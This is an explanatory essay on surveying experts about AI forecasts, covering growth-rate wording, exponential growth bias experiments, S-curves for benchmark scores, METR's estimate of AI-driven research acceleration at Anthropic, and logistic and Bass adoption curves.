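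Machines can produce intervals that are only slightly too narrow. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a model built specifically to extend series of numbers, whose 50% and 80% intervals had coverage only about two percentage points too low. That task is easier, because the model is given a long record of the same quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters at estimating the probabilities of events. The institute planned to add quantile questions that fall, which would show whether AI systems are as good at intervals.

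## Asking about growth rates and doubling times

An expert who forecasts AI revenue in multiples is also forecasting how fast it will grow. A survey can ask directly how fast an indicator will grow, in any of three forms that convert exactly into one another. *Annual growth*, g, is the proportion by which the indicator rises in a year. The *logarithmic growth rate*, r, is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. *Doubling time*, D, is the time the indicator takes to double.

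r = ln(1 + g)

D = ln 2 / r

An indicator that triples in a year has annual growth of 200%, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.10 per year and a doubling time of 7.6 months. Epidemiologists use logarithmic growth rates and doubling times for outbreaks, and *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* calls doubling time more intuitive. AI forecasters also count orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) per year.

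| Doubling time | Annual growth | Logarithmic rate per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 700% | 2.08 | 0.90 | 512 |
| 7 months | 228% | 1.19 | 0.52 | 35 |
| 12 months | 100% | 0.69 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 24 months | 41% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.8 |

The logarithmic rate looks the least natural, but it is the easiest to calculate with because the rates for successive years can be added to give the rate for the whole period. An indicator that grows by 100% one year and falls by 50% the next ends where it started. Its annual percentage growth averages 25% even though it has not risen overall, while its logarithmic rates of 0.69 and −0.69 average zero.

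Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in level. Over 36 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 35, one that doubles every six months by a factor of 64, and one that doubles every four months by a factor of 512. The dates at which they reach a given level differ much less. The quantity that doubles every four months reaches 35 times its starting value after about 21 months, only 15 months before the one that doubles every seven. Two experts whose forecasts of a level are far apart may therefore disagree only modestly about when the indicator will reach a given level.

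Phrases such as "twice as fast" are ambiguous. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, calls a newer trend of doubling every 3.5 months twice as fast "in log space" as the original trend of doubling every seven months. But an expert could also take "twice as fast" to mean twice the annual percentage growth, or 456% instead of 228%, which is a doubling time of 4.8 months. Over three years, task length would grow about 1,250-fold on the first reading and about 170-fold on the second.

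"Halfway between two trends" is ambiguous in the same way. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. If the two trends have doubling times of four and seven months, averaging the doubling times gives 93-fold growth over 36 months, averaging the logarithmic growth rates gives 134-fold, and averaging the final levels gives 274-fold.

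Quantiles are safer to convert than averages. If one growth rate holds for the whole period, the 75% quantile for the rate gives the 75% quantile for the level. The order reverses for doubling times because a shorter doubling time means a higher level, so the 25% quantile for the doubling time gives the 75% quantile for the level.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a level in January 2026 by judging a rate. The best model could then complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, and the long-run trend implied that this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours (a doubling time of about 5.1 months) in case growth had sped up. Her 20% quantile was 15 hours (about 7.3 months) and her 80% quantile was 40 hours (about 3.8 months).

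By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts had been much too conservative. The two models came out two and a half months apart, so the estimates taken at face value imply a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true pace could have been anywhere from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that these figures come from fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which it crosses 50%. METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Over a short period, an error in either measurement can be larger than the growth between them.

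### Exponential growth bias

People who extrapolate compound growth in their heads usually give values that are far too low. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and asked for a later value. Five steps later, this series reaches about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The underestimates were worse when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

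Stango and Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), describe the error with a single number, θ. Someone who knows the present value PV and the growth rate i per period perceives the value after t periods as

PV × (1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

A person with θ = 0 gets the right answer, and a person with θ = 1 expects no growth. People with values in between answer as if they had applied the right rate for too few periods. A person with θ = 0.4 treats 36 months of growth as 21.6 months, so they expect a quantity that doubles every seven months to grow by a factor of 8.5 instead of 35. Stango and Zinman found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less.

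Exponential growth is hard to judge partly because it looks unimpressive for most of its course. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the growth of epidemics, illustrates this with an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water and gains more, the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but after five it is only about 1.5% full.

### Wording and the COVID-19 experiments

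Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans recruited online at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

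In a second study, a three-sentence warning about this mistake made the estimates more curved. The warning also said that US cases were doubling every three days, which the comparison group wasn't told, so the improvement may have come from that number instead. The third study avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half of the participants then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly. The others first gave four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 2.73 times as high.

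Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared two ways of describing the same growth rate. They told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, that a country had 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days. Half of each group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and half estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The researchers asked the students not to use calculators.

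| Students learned | Students estimated | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Growth of 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

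Giving a doubling time helped, and asking for a time helped more. The median answer of 15,000 is close to what simple addition would give, since adding 26% of 974 every day for 30 days makes about 8,600. Counting doublings is much easier. Going from about 1,000 to 1 million takes ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days.

Stango and Zinman's formula gives θ = 0.61 for the first row of the table and 0.20 for the second. If the students in the first row had believed in the slower growth that θ = 0.61 implies, similar students who estimated a time should have answered about 76 days, but their median answer was 30. When the growth was 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, the same calculation gives θ = 0.37 for students who read the percentage and slightly below zero for those who read the doubling time. So θ usefully summarizes one set of answers, but surveyors can't measure it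 once for each expert and use it to correct all of that expert's answers.

Wording also affected how people compared two growth rates. Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer was about 985,000, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students who saw percentages and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. When the question was how much time the country would gain before reaching a million cases, the median was 60 days with percentages and 50 days, the correct answer, with doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports the same medians and percentages for the slower growth rate, from groups of the same size, so it shouldn't count as a second experiment.

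These results favor event-date questions, but only for working out where a known growth rate leads. The students knew the growth rate, whereas an expert on AI has to judge it too, so the experiment doesn't guarantee that event-date questions will work better for AI forecasts. When asked for a level, the public expected METR's task length to double in about eight months, but when asked for a date, it didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2037.

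### Expertise, and good reasons to expect a slowdown

Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. Daily experience with growth processes made no difference in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, and Lammers and colleagues cite later work that found the bias in people with more mathematical training. Most of Schonger and Sele's students who knew about the bias still underestimated the growth. Teaching has had mixed results. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study, reports that short educational prompts reduced the bias. In other experiments, lessons did almost nothing.

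An AI researcher could avoid the error by doing the calculation in a spreadsheet. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they have time to do this, but we don't know how many do.

However, a forecast below the trend isn't proof of bias. Participants in Lammers and colleagues' third study would have had to multiply the current number of cases by 32 to follow the doubling time they had read, but US cases rose about eightfold in the 15 days after March 24, 2020, by Johns Hopkins University's count. The intermediate steps helped people see what steady doubling implies, but a person who expected lockdowns to slow the virus was right to give a lower number.

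Forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk (XPT) made this distinction. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes the teams' reasons. One question was how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet, a 2012 system. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. One team calculated that, at the same pace, the improvement would reach 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Some forecasters followed that trend. Others thought the pace would be hard to sustain, or pointed out that hardly anyone was still submitting results to the table that tracked it.

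A team that wrote down 9,768 and then forecast far less was not showing exponential growth bias, though its reasons may have been poor. On another question, about spending on the largest training run, a team noted that if the old trend continued, spending would soon exceed the total budgets of even the biggest companies.

Asking for the growth rate in each part of the period can separate the two explanations. An expert who expects a slowdown will give a higher rate for 2027 than for 2030 and can say what will cause the change, while one who failed to compound the growth will give a steady rate that doesn't match their own level forecast. The software could then show the growth rates and the level forecast side by side and let the expert decide which to keep. Showing the level that the past trend implies would also reveal the mistake, but it would anchor every expert to the same number, so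 it should come after the first answer.

### Prices and returns

*Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts* (Glaser, Langer, Reynders and Weber, 2007) compared people who forecast future stock prices, which are levels, with people who forecast returns for the same stocks, which are rates. The people who forecast returns expected higher returns than the price forecasts implied when prices had been rising, and lower returns when prices had been falling. Asking for a rate made people continue the trend, while asking for a level drew their forecasts back toward earlier values.

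Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019) followed this up in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, with three studies of people who differed in expertise. Asking for returns again led to higher expectations than asking for prices, but showing people a chart of past returns led to lower expectations than showing them a chart of past prices. Experience did not prevent the effect, but it was smaller among people who did well on a test of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

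If this carries over to AI, a panel asked for the growth rate of a rising indicator will predict faster growth than a panel asked for its level, and the baseline's format will matter too. Shares are an imperfect comparison because their past returns are of little use in predicting future ones, whereas AI indicators have had strong trends for years, and forecasts that continued the trend have often been more accurate. Still, analysts should not assume that experts disagree because a growth rate from one survey differs from a rate calculated from level forecasts in another. A surveyor can measure the effect by randomly assigning half the panel to each version of the question.

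### How far has each field come?

ESPAI has asked a rate question of an unusual kind. In the 2023 round, AI researchers named the area they had worked in longest and estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had come since they started. Someone who has worked in an area for n years and answers f can expect, at the same pace, to wait another

n(1 − f) / f

years. Ten years and an answer of one third gives 20 more years. The median of these projections was 19 years, according to Grace and colleagues. Asked directly, respondents put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 24 years away, and of machines doing every occupation 93 years away.

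The 19-year and 24-year figures are fairly consistent. The extrapolation covers one area at a time, and machines can't do every task until they can do the tasks in the slowest area, so the date for every task should be later. The result is also weak evidence that the 93-year figure is the outlier.

But the calculation assumes a constant pace, and most respondents thought the pace had changed. In 2023, 60% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half. Suppose the researcher with ten years' experience thinks that the last five years brought twice as much progress as the first five. The last five years then covered two-ninths of the distance, and at that pace the remaining two-thirds would take 15 years instead of 20.

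The projection is also very sensitive to small differences between answers when the fractions are low. After five years in a field, an answer of 10% implies another 45 years to human level, and an answer of 5% implies another 95. Nobody has defined what a tenth of the way to human level is, so two researchers who agree about what their field has achieved could easily give these two answers. The question is worth keeping because its answers can be compared between rounds, but dates calculated from them deserve little trust.

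### Growth rates hidden in level forecasts

Hadshar compares growth rates derived from XPT forecasts with Epoch AI's for algorithmic progress (how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result) and for spending on the largest training run. The XPT forecasters were not asked for these rates. They gave quantiles for levels, and Hadshar calculated the growth between dates.

| | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
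|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| The same as a doubling time | 17 to 6 months | 40 to 18 months | 24 to 16 months |
| Growth in spending a year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| The same as a doubling time | 2.4 to 1.1 years | 11 to 7 years | 12 to 4 years |

Hadshar warns that the tournament's ranges, which are lower and much narrower than Epoch AI's, are not directly comparable with them. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals for the growth rate itself. Each XPT range comes from the median forecasts of the 5% and 95% quantiles at two dates, apparently by calculating one growth rate between the low quantiles and another between the high ones. The narrow ranges therefore don't show that the tournament's forecasters were confident of slow growth.

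Suppose a forecaster's 90% interval for spending is $10–100 million in 2024 and $50–500 million in 2050. Both ends rise fivefold, or 6.4% a year, so the growth range they imply has zero width. Yet the same forecaster could think it possible that spending rises from $10 million to $500 million, which is 16% a year, or that it falls from $100 million to $50 million. The width of the implied range therefore reveals almost nothing about how sure the forecaster is of the growth rate.

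The lower rates are better evidence of a real disagreement, but the periods differ. The XPT figures for spending are averages over 26 years. If spending grew by 60% a year for five years and then stopped growing, the average would be 9.5%, well within the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters may have expected much faster growth in the 2020s than the averages in the table. This matters less for algorithmic progress, because those forecasts ran only to 2030. Hadshar gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35–0.75 in one place and 0.21–0.65 in another, and only the second overlaps with the experts' range.

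Epoch AI also had access to research published after the tournament closed in October 2022. It extrapolated its figures from past trends and did not adopt them as its overall view. The comparison would have been fairer if the forecasters had been asked for quantiles of the annual growth rate over a stated period, such as 2024 to 2030.

### Benchmark scores that rise along an S-curve

Benchmark scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. They tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated this pattern, in which a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

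He describes this as progress on a log curve, which works for low scores. Above 50%, another doubling is impossible, and the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a better guide. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 on that scale, and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, so the two steps are indeed similar. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. If a model's score rises by 0.71 on the log-odds scale every few months, the percentages run as follows:

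| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% | 60% | 75% | 86% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two scores and added two percentage points at each step would underestimate the last score, expecting 18%. One who saw only the rise from 42% to 60% and added 18 points at each step would overestimate later scores, expecting them to pass 100% within three more steps. Both would miss that the underlying pace was constant.

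The same scale helps to interpret forecasts. In LEAP's medians for FrontierMath (31%, 55% and 75% for 2025, 2027 and 2030), the pace falls from 12 percentage points a year to about 7, which the 100% ceiling might explain. But the pace also falls on the log-odds scale, from 0.50 to 0.30 a year. So the medians describe a real slowdown in progress, whether because the experts thought the last problems would be unusually hard or because they read the scores as Todd once did. The log-odds scale can also mislead, because a benchmark may contain a cluster of very hard problems that would flatten the curve early.

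### Judging an acceleration

Whether growth is speeding up is a harder question than how fast it is, because answering it requires comparing two uncertain rates. The answer also depends on what the analyst adds together. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

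If one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. An expert who correctly forecasts "no acceleration" for each company could therefore be wrong to forecast it for the industry.

In November 2026, after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

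Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

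The overall estimate is still a judgment. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. Readers can examine the index but must take the rest on trust, much as they would an expert's answer in a survey.

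METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is also looser than a survey answer. "Would not be surprised" has no probability attached, so nobody can check the range's coverage later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) nevertheless labels it a "CI", as though it were a confidence interval like the one for the index. Most of the METR staff on the project thought the answer was "about twice", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Asking each of them for quantiles would have shown how much they disagreed.

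dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same graph several ways and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Separating the jump from the faster growth matters for extrapolation, because the growth can continue but the jump may never happen again.

The comparison period also needs to be stated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the earlier period as the twelve months before October 2025, which is shorter than the period in Bot Mutiny's account. The threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy uses another baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. If progress was already speeding up during 2025, these baselines give different ratios.

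Near a threshold, such details can decide the answer. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. A reader who knows only whether the figure is above or below 2 is missing nearly all the information in it.

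METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, calculates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if that is right. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their logarithmic growth rates add. If both had been growing at the same rate and only efficiency growth sped up, its rate would have to triple for the combined rate to double. If efficiency had been growing twice as fast as compute, its rate would have to rise 2.5-fold.

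Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with the same amount of computing, progress rises with the square root of the work done. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes the speed-up in methods as two- to threefold, which requires four to nine times as much work. She then allows for good ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is close. However, the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because another reasonable weighting of work against computing would change her answer greatly.

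Forecasters have changed their dates substantially because of METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from it that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 was under 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason. They also used other trends, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated.

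A survey panel could avoid most of the ambiguity by using Epoch AI's public index instead of a company's private one. The organizers would show experts how many points the best score gained in each of the past three years, then ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of its gain in 2027. Dividing those answers by any past year's gain gives the acceleration relative to that year, so no expert has to decide what "twice as fast" means.

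## Drawing adoption curves from expert judgment

Like benchmark scores, the share of people who use a new technology usually rises along an S-curve, slowing at the end as fewer people are left to adopt it. Forecasters call the graph of this share a *diffusion curve*. Once an expert has chosen its shape, the curve gives a forecast of the level at every date, including distant dates the expert never considered. The expert then has far fewer questions to answer, but a modest assumption about the shape can greatly change the forecast for 2040.

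### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest diffusion curve is the *logistic*:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

K is the *ceiling*, the level that the indicator approaches but never passes. The *midpoint*, t₀, is the date when the indicator reaches half its ceiling, which is also when it grows fastest. The *speed*, b, is the logarithmic growth rate while the indicator is still far below its ceiling. With b = 0.35 per year, the indicator at first doubles about every two years.

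The *Bass model* separates two reasons for adopting. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on the sales histories of eleven products. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

and multiplying F by the ceiling gives the level of the indicator. The factor 1 − F stands for the people still to come. The *coefficient of innovation*, p, is the yearly rate at which they adopt independently, perhaps after reading about the product. The *coefficient of imitation*, q, is the extra push from people who already have it. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half have adopted. Growth is fastest ln(q/p) / (p + q) years after launch. If p is close to zero, the Bass curve is nearly a logistic with speed q.

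Bass found that the model predicted the size and timing of sales peaks well on historical data, and *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the same pattern has recurred across many products and countries. S-curves are therefore common, but it is a separate question whether anyone can tell in advance which one a technology will follow.

### Questions an expert can answer

Experts on workplace AI have no intuition for the values of p or q. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports published averages for p ranging from 0.0007 to 0.03. With q at 0.38, this difference between two small numbers moves the fastest growth from about 17 years after launch to about six.

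It's better to ask experts about things they can picture and use software to find the curve's parameters. *New Product Sales Forecasting Using A Growth Curve Model* restates the logistic curve's parameters as growth characteristics that expert panels can specify more easily. For AI adoption, a surveyor could ask for the ceiling, the level on two or three dates, the year of fastest growth, and some past technologies that spread similarly.

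The ceiling and the levels on two dates determine a logistic curve, so the expert's estimate of the year of fastest growth can be used to check the other answers. An expert who starts from 4.1% of work hours in November 2024 and expects 18% at the end of 2030, with a ceiling of 30%, implies that growth will be fastest in late 2029. If the same expert names 2036, the answers conflict, and the expert should see the curve and decide which answer to change. Seeing the curve also helps protect against exponential growth bias.

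The ceiling is the hardest of these questions. "What share of work hours will AI eventually assist?" has no date, so nobody could settle it. A close substitute is "What is the highest share that AI will assist in any quarter before 2051?", which the expert can answer with quantiles like any other level question. Those quantiles must be consistent with the earlier ones. Someone who gives a 25% chance that AI assists more than 28% of work hours in 2030 must give at least a 25% chance that the ceiling is above 28%.

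Before answering, experts should think about which work people would still do without AI, and why. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It found that at least one in five workers uses generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but that in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half do. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Use could therefore grow a good deal if the reluctant workers caught up with their colleagues, even if AI stopped improving. But the gap may reflect lasting differences in what people want to do themselves.

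### Two points, three ceilings

The two levels for work hours, 4.1% (the revised baseline) and 18% (Murphy and colleagues' median), are about 6.1 years apart. For any ceiling K, in percent, the speed of the logistic curve through both is

b = [ln(18 / (K − 18)) − ln(4.1 / (K − 4.1))] / 6.1

which gives 0.27 per year for a ceiling of 100% and 0.37 for a ceiling of 30%. The curves then run as follows:

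| Ceiling | Fastest growth | Spring 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2036 | 6.0% | 11.4% | 18% | 45% | 76% |
| 60% | 2033 | 6.1% | 11.6% | 18% | 39% | 53% |
| 30% | 2029 | 6.5% | 12.6% | 18% | 27% | 29.5% |

The highest and lowest curves stay within about one percentage point of each other before 2030, but ten years later they differ by 46 points. The St. Louis Fed figure for the second quarter of 2026, 6.3%, falls between them and provides very little evidence about which curve is right. Suppose an expert thought ceilings of 30% and 100% equally likely, and the survey's chance error has a standard deviation of half a point. Seeing 6.3% should raise the expert's probability for the lower ceiling from 50% to about 53%.

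Asking for a forecast at a third date and solving for the ceiling doesn't work either. LEAP's medians were 4% for the end of 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, and the only logistic curve through all three has a ceiling of 37%. If the 2027 median had been 9%, the ceiling would have been 24%. If it had been 7%, no logistic curve would fit, because proportional growth would be speeding up. Most people answer such questions in whole numbers, so the implied ceiling depends mainly on how they round.

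More data will help, but only after a long wait. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves that when imitation drives most adoption, nobody can estimate the number of eventual adopters until at least two-thirds of the way from launch to the peak in new adoptions. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that would be mid-2027 on the 30% curve and early 2032 on the 100% curve. The proof assumes an exact count of adopters, so the wait would be longer with survey data, which has sampling error.

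Until then, a forecast for 2040 depends on someone's opinion of the ceiling, and the analyst should include the full uncertainty of that opinion in the forecast. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) describes a way to do this with the Bass model. The analyst expresses the experts' uncertainty as a probability distribution over p, q and the ceiling, draws many sets of values from it, and calculates an adoption path for each. As adoption data arrive, the analyst updates the distribution and the experts' initial opinions matter less, although their opinions about the ceiling will still matter for most of the period that planners care about.

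If an expert gave each of the three ceilings in the table a one-third chance, the forecast for 2040 would be 29.5%, 53% or 76% with equal probability. A single curve through the middle would hide nearly all of this uncertainty. A surveyor interested mainly in 2040 should also ask for that year's level directly, and use the curve to fill in the years between the answers.

### Forecasting by analogy

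Analysts who lack data on a new product often borrow the Bass model's p and q from an older product. When Bass and colleagues forecast US satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999, they asked managers whether the adoption pattern would look more like color television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The results were promising, but only five later observations were available to test the forecast.

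In a much larger test, *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) fitted Bass curves to 23 electronic products launched in the US before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, and used them to forecast yearly sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. All four methods tended to produce large percentage errors. Averaging the parameters of several older products worked better than using those of the most similar one, and five or six products gave nearly all the benefit. Averages from published tables did worse than parameters the researchers estimated themselves.

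The researchers left out older products whose sales no sensible Bass curve could fit, which should have made the forecasts in this test more accurate. But they forecast sales, which include replacements and second purchases and are harder to predict than the number of adopters. Forecasts of the share of people using AI might therefore have smaller errors, but there is little reason to expect them to be accurate.

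People also choose analogies badly. They favor recent or easily remembered products, or ones that resemble the new product only superficially, and they tend to stick with their first choice even after seeing a better one. If a recent product's sales haven't peaked, standard fitting methods also tend to underestimate p and overestimate q.

The personal computer and the internet are the obvious comparisons for AI at work. Both required employers to buy equipment or install connections, whereas most office workers could open a chatbot on the computer they already had. That is a reason to expect AI adoption to start faster, but it is little help in estimating the ceiling. An organizer could have each expert name five or six past technologies, including at least one disappointment, before showing anyone a curve. People mostly remember technologies that succeeded, so a list made from memory will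 suggest ceilings that are too high.

In another approach, experts rate a product's attributes and a statistical model converts the ratings into Bass parameters. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) describes a 2014 study of this kind by Lee and colleagues. The model must be trained on earlier products, so researchers still have to decide which ones are comparable.

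Most researchers use analogies only for p and q and estimate the ceiling by other means, such as surveys of potential customers. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, similarly recommend building the forecast around a formal model and choosing a suitable method for each input. They also note that forecasters rarely, if ever, give a probability distribution for a new product's adoption, so there is hardly any record of how often outcomes fall inside judged ranges. In one survey of companies that they cite, new-product forecasts typically extended no more than 36 months ahead, so there is even less experience with 15-year horizons.

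### What counts as adoption

An expert can't judge the ceiling of an adoption curve without knowing what the indicator counts, and current US measures of AI adoption range from 6% to over 50%. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the latest result. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) looks at which businesses pay for AI. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs and publishes the results in *Artificial Intelligence*.

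| What is counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that pay for an AI product or service | more than 50% | September 2026 |
| Business establishments that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | reported December 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% | August 2026 |
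| Work hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | second quarter of 2026 |

The payments figure comes from Ramp, which issues business payment cards and whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm. The Census figure gives every firm the same weight, regardless of size. Weighting by employment raises it a lot, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that a survey of executives at about the same time put the share of the labor force at AI-using firms at 78%. Allen thinks most of the spread comes from differences in who answers and what they count, but suspects that some executives may also feel pressure to report using AI.

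Even "user" is a loose term. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of the people who said they used AI at work hadn't used it in the previous week.

The business survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. About 9% expected to at the start of 2025, and actual use had reached roughly that level by the end of June. More recently, firms have underestimated their adoption. The share now using AI is 25.0%, which is 2.3 percentage points more than firms predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expect to be using it six months from now. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) suggests that use stood at 18% to 20% when firms made the earlier prediction. If so, they missed between a third and a half of the growth, even though predicting their own behavior over half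 a year is about the easiest adoption forecast there is.

### Where one S-curve fails

Neither the logistic curve nor the Bass model allows adoption to fall. In the summer of 2025, the share of large US firms using AI appeared to peak at about 14% and then slip to 12%. An analyst who fitted an S-curve then would have put the ceiling just above the current level. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and that by February about 30% of large firms said yes. The new wording may explain that jump, but it can't explain the further rise to about 40% by October. The bureau has since changed the question again, and now asks about "Super Intelligence", so another break in the series is possible.

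Real declines happen too, especially when a new generation of products replaces the last. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* describes research on electronic products. Demand for most of them rose and then fell, with hardly any plateau. Managers needed to estimate only how long a product would sell, when sales would peak and how high the peak would be.

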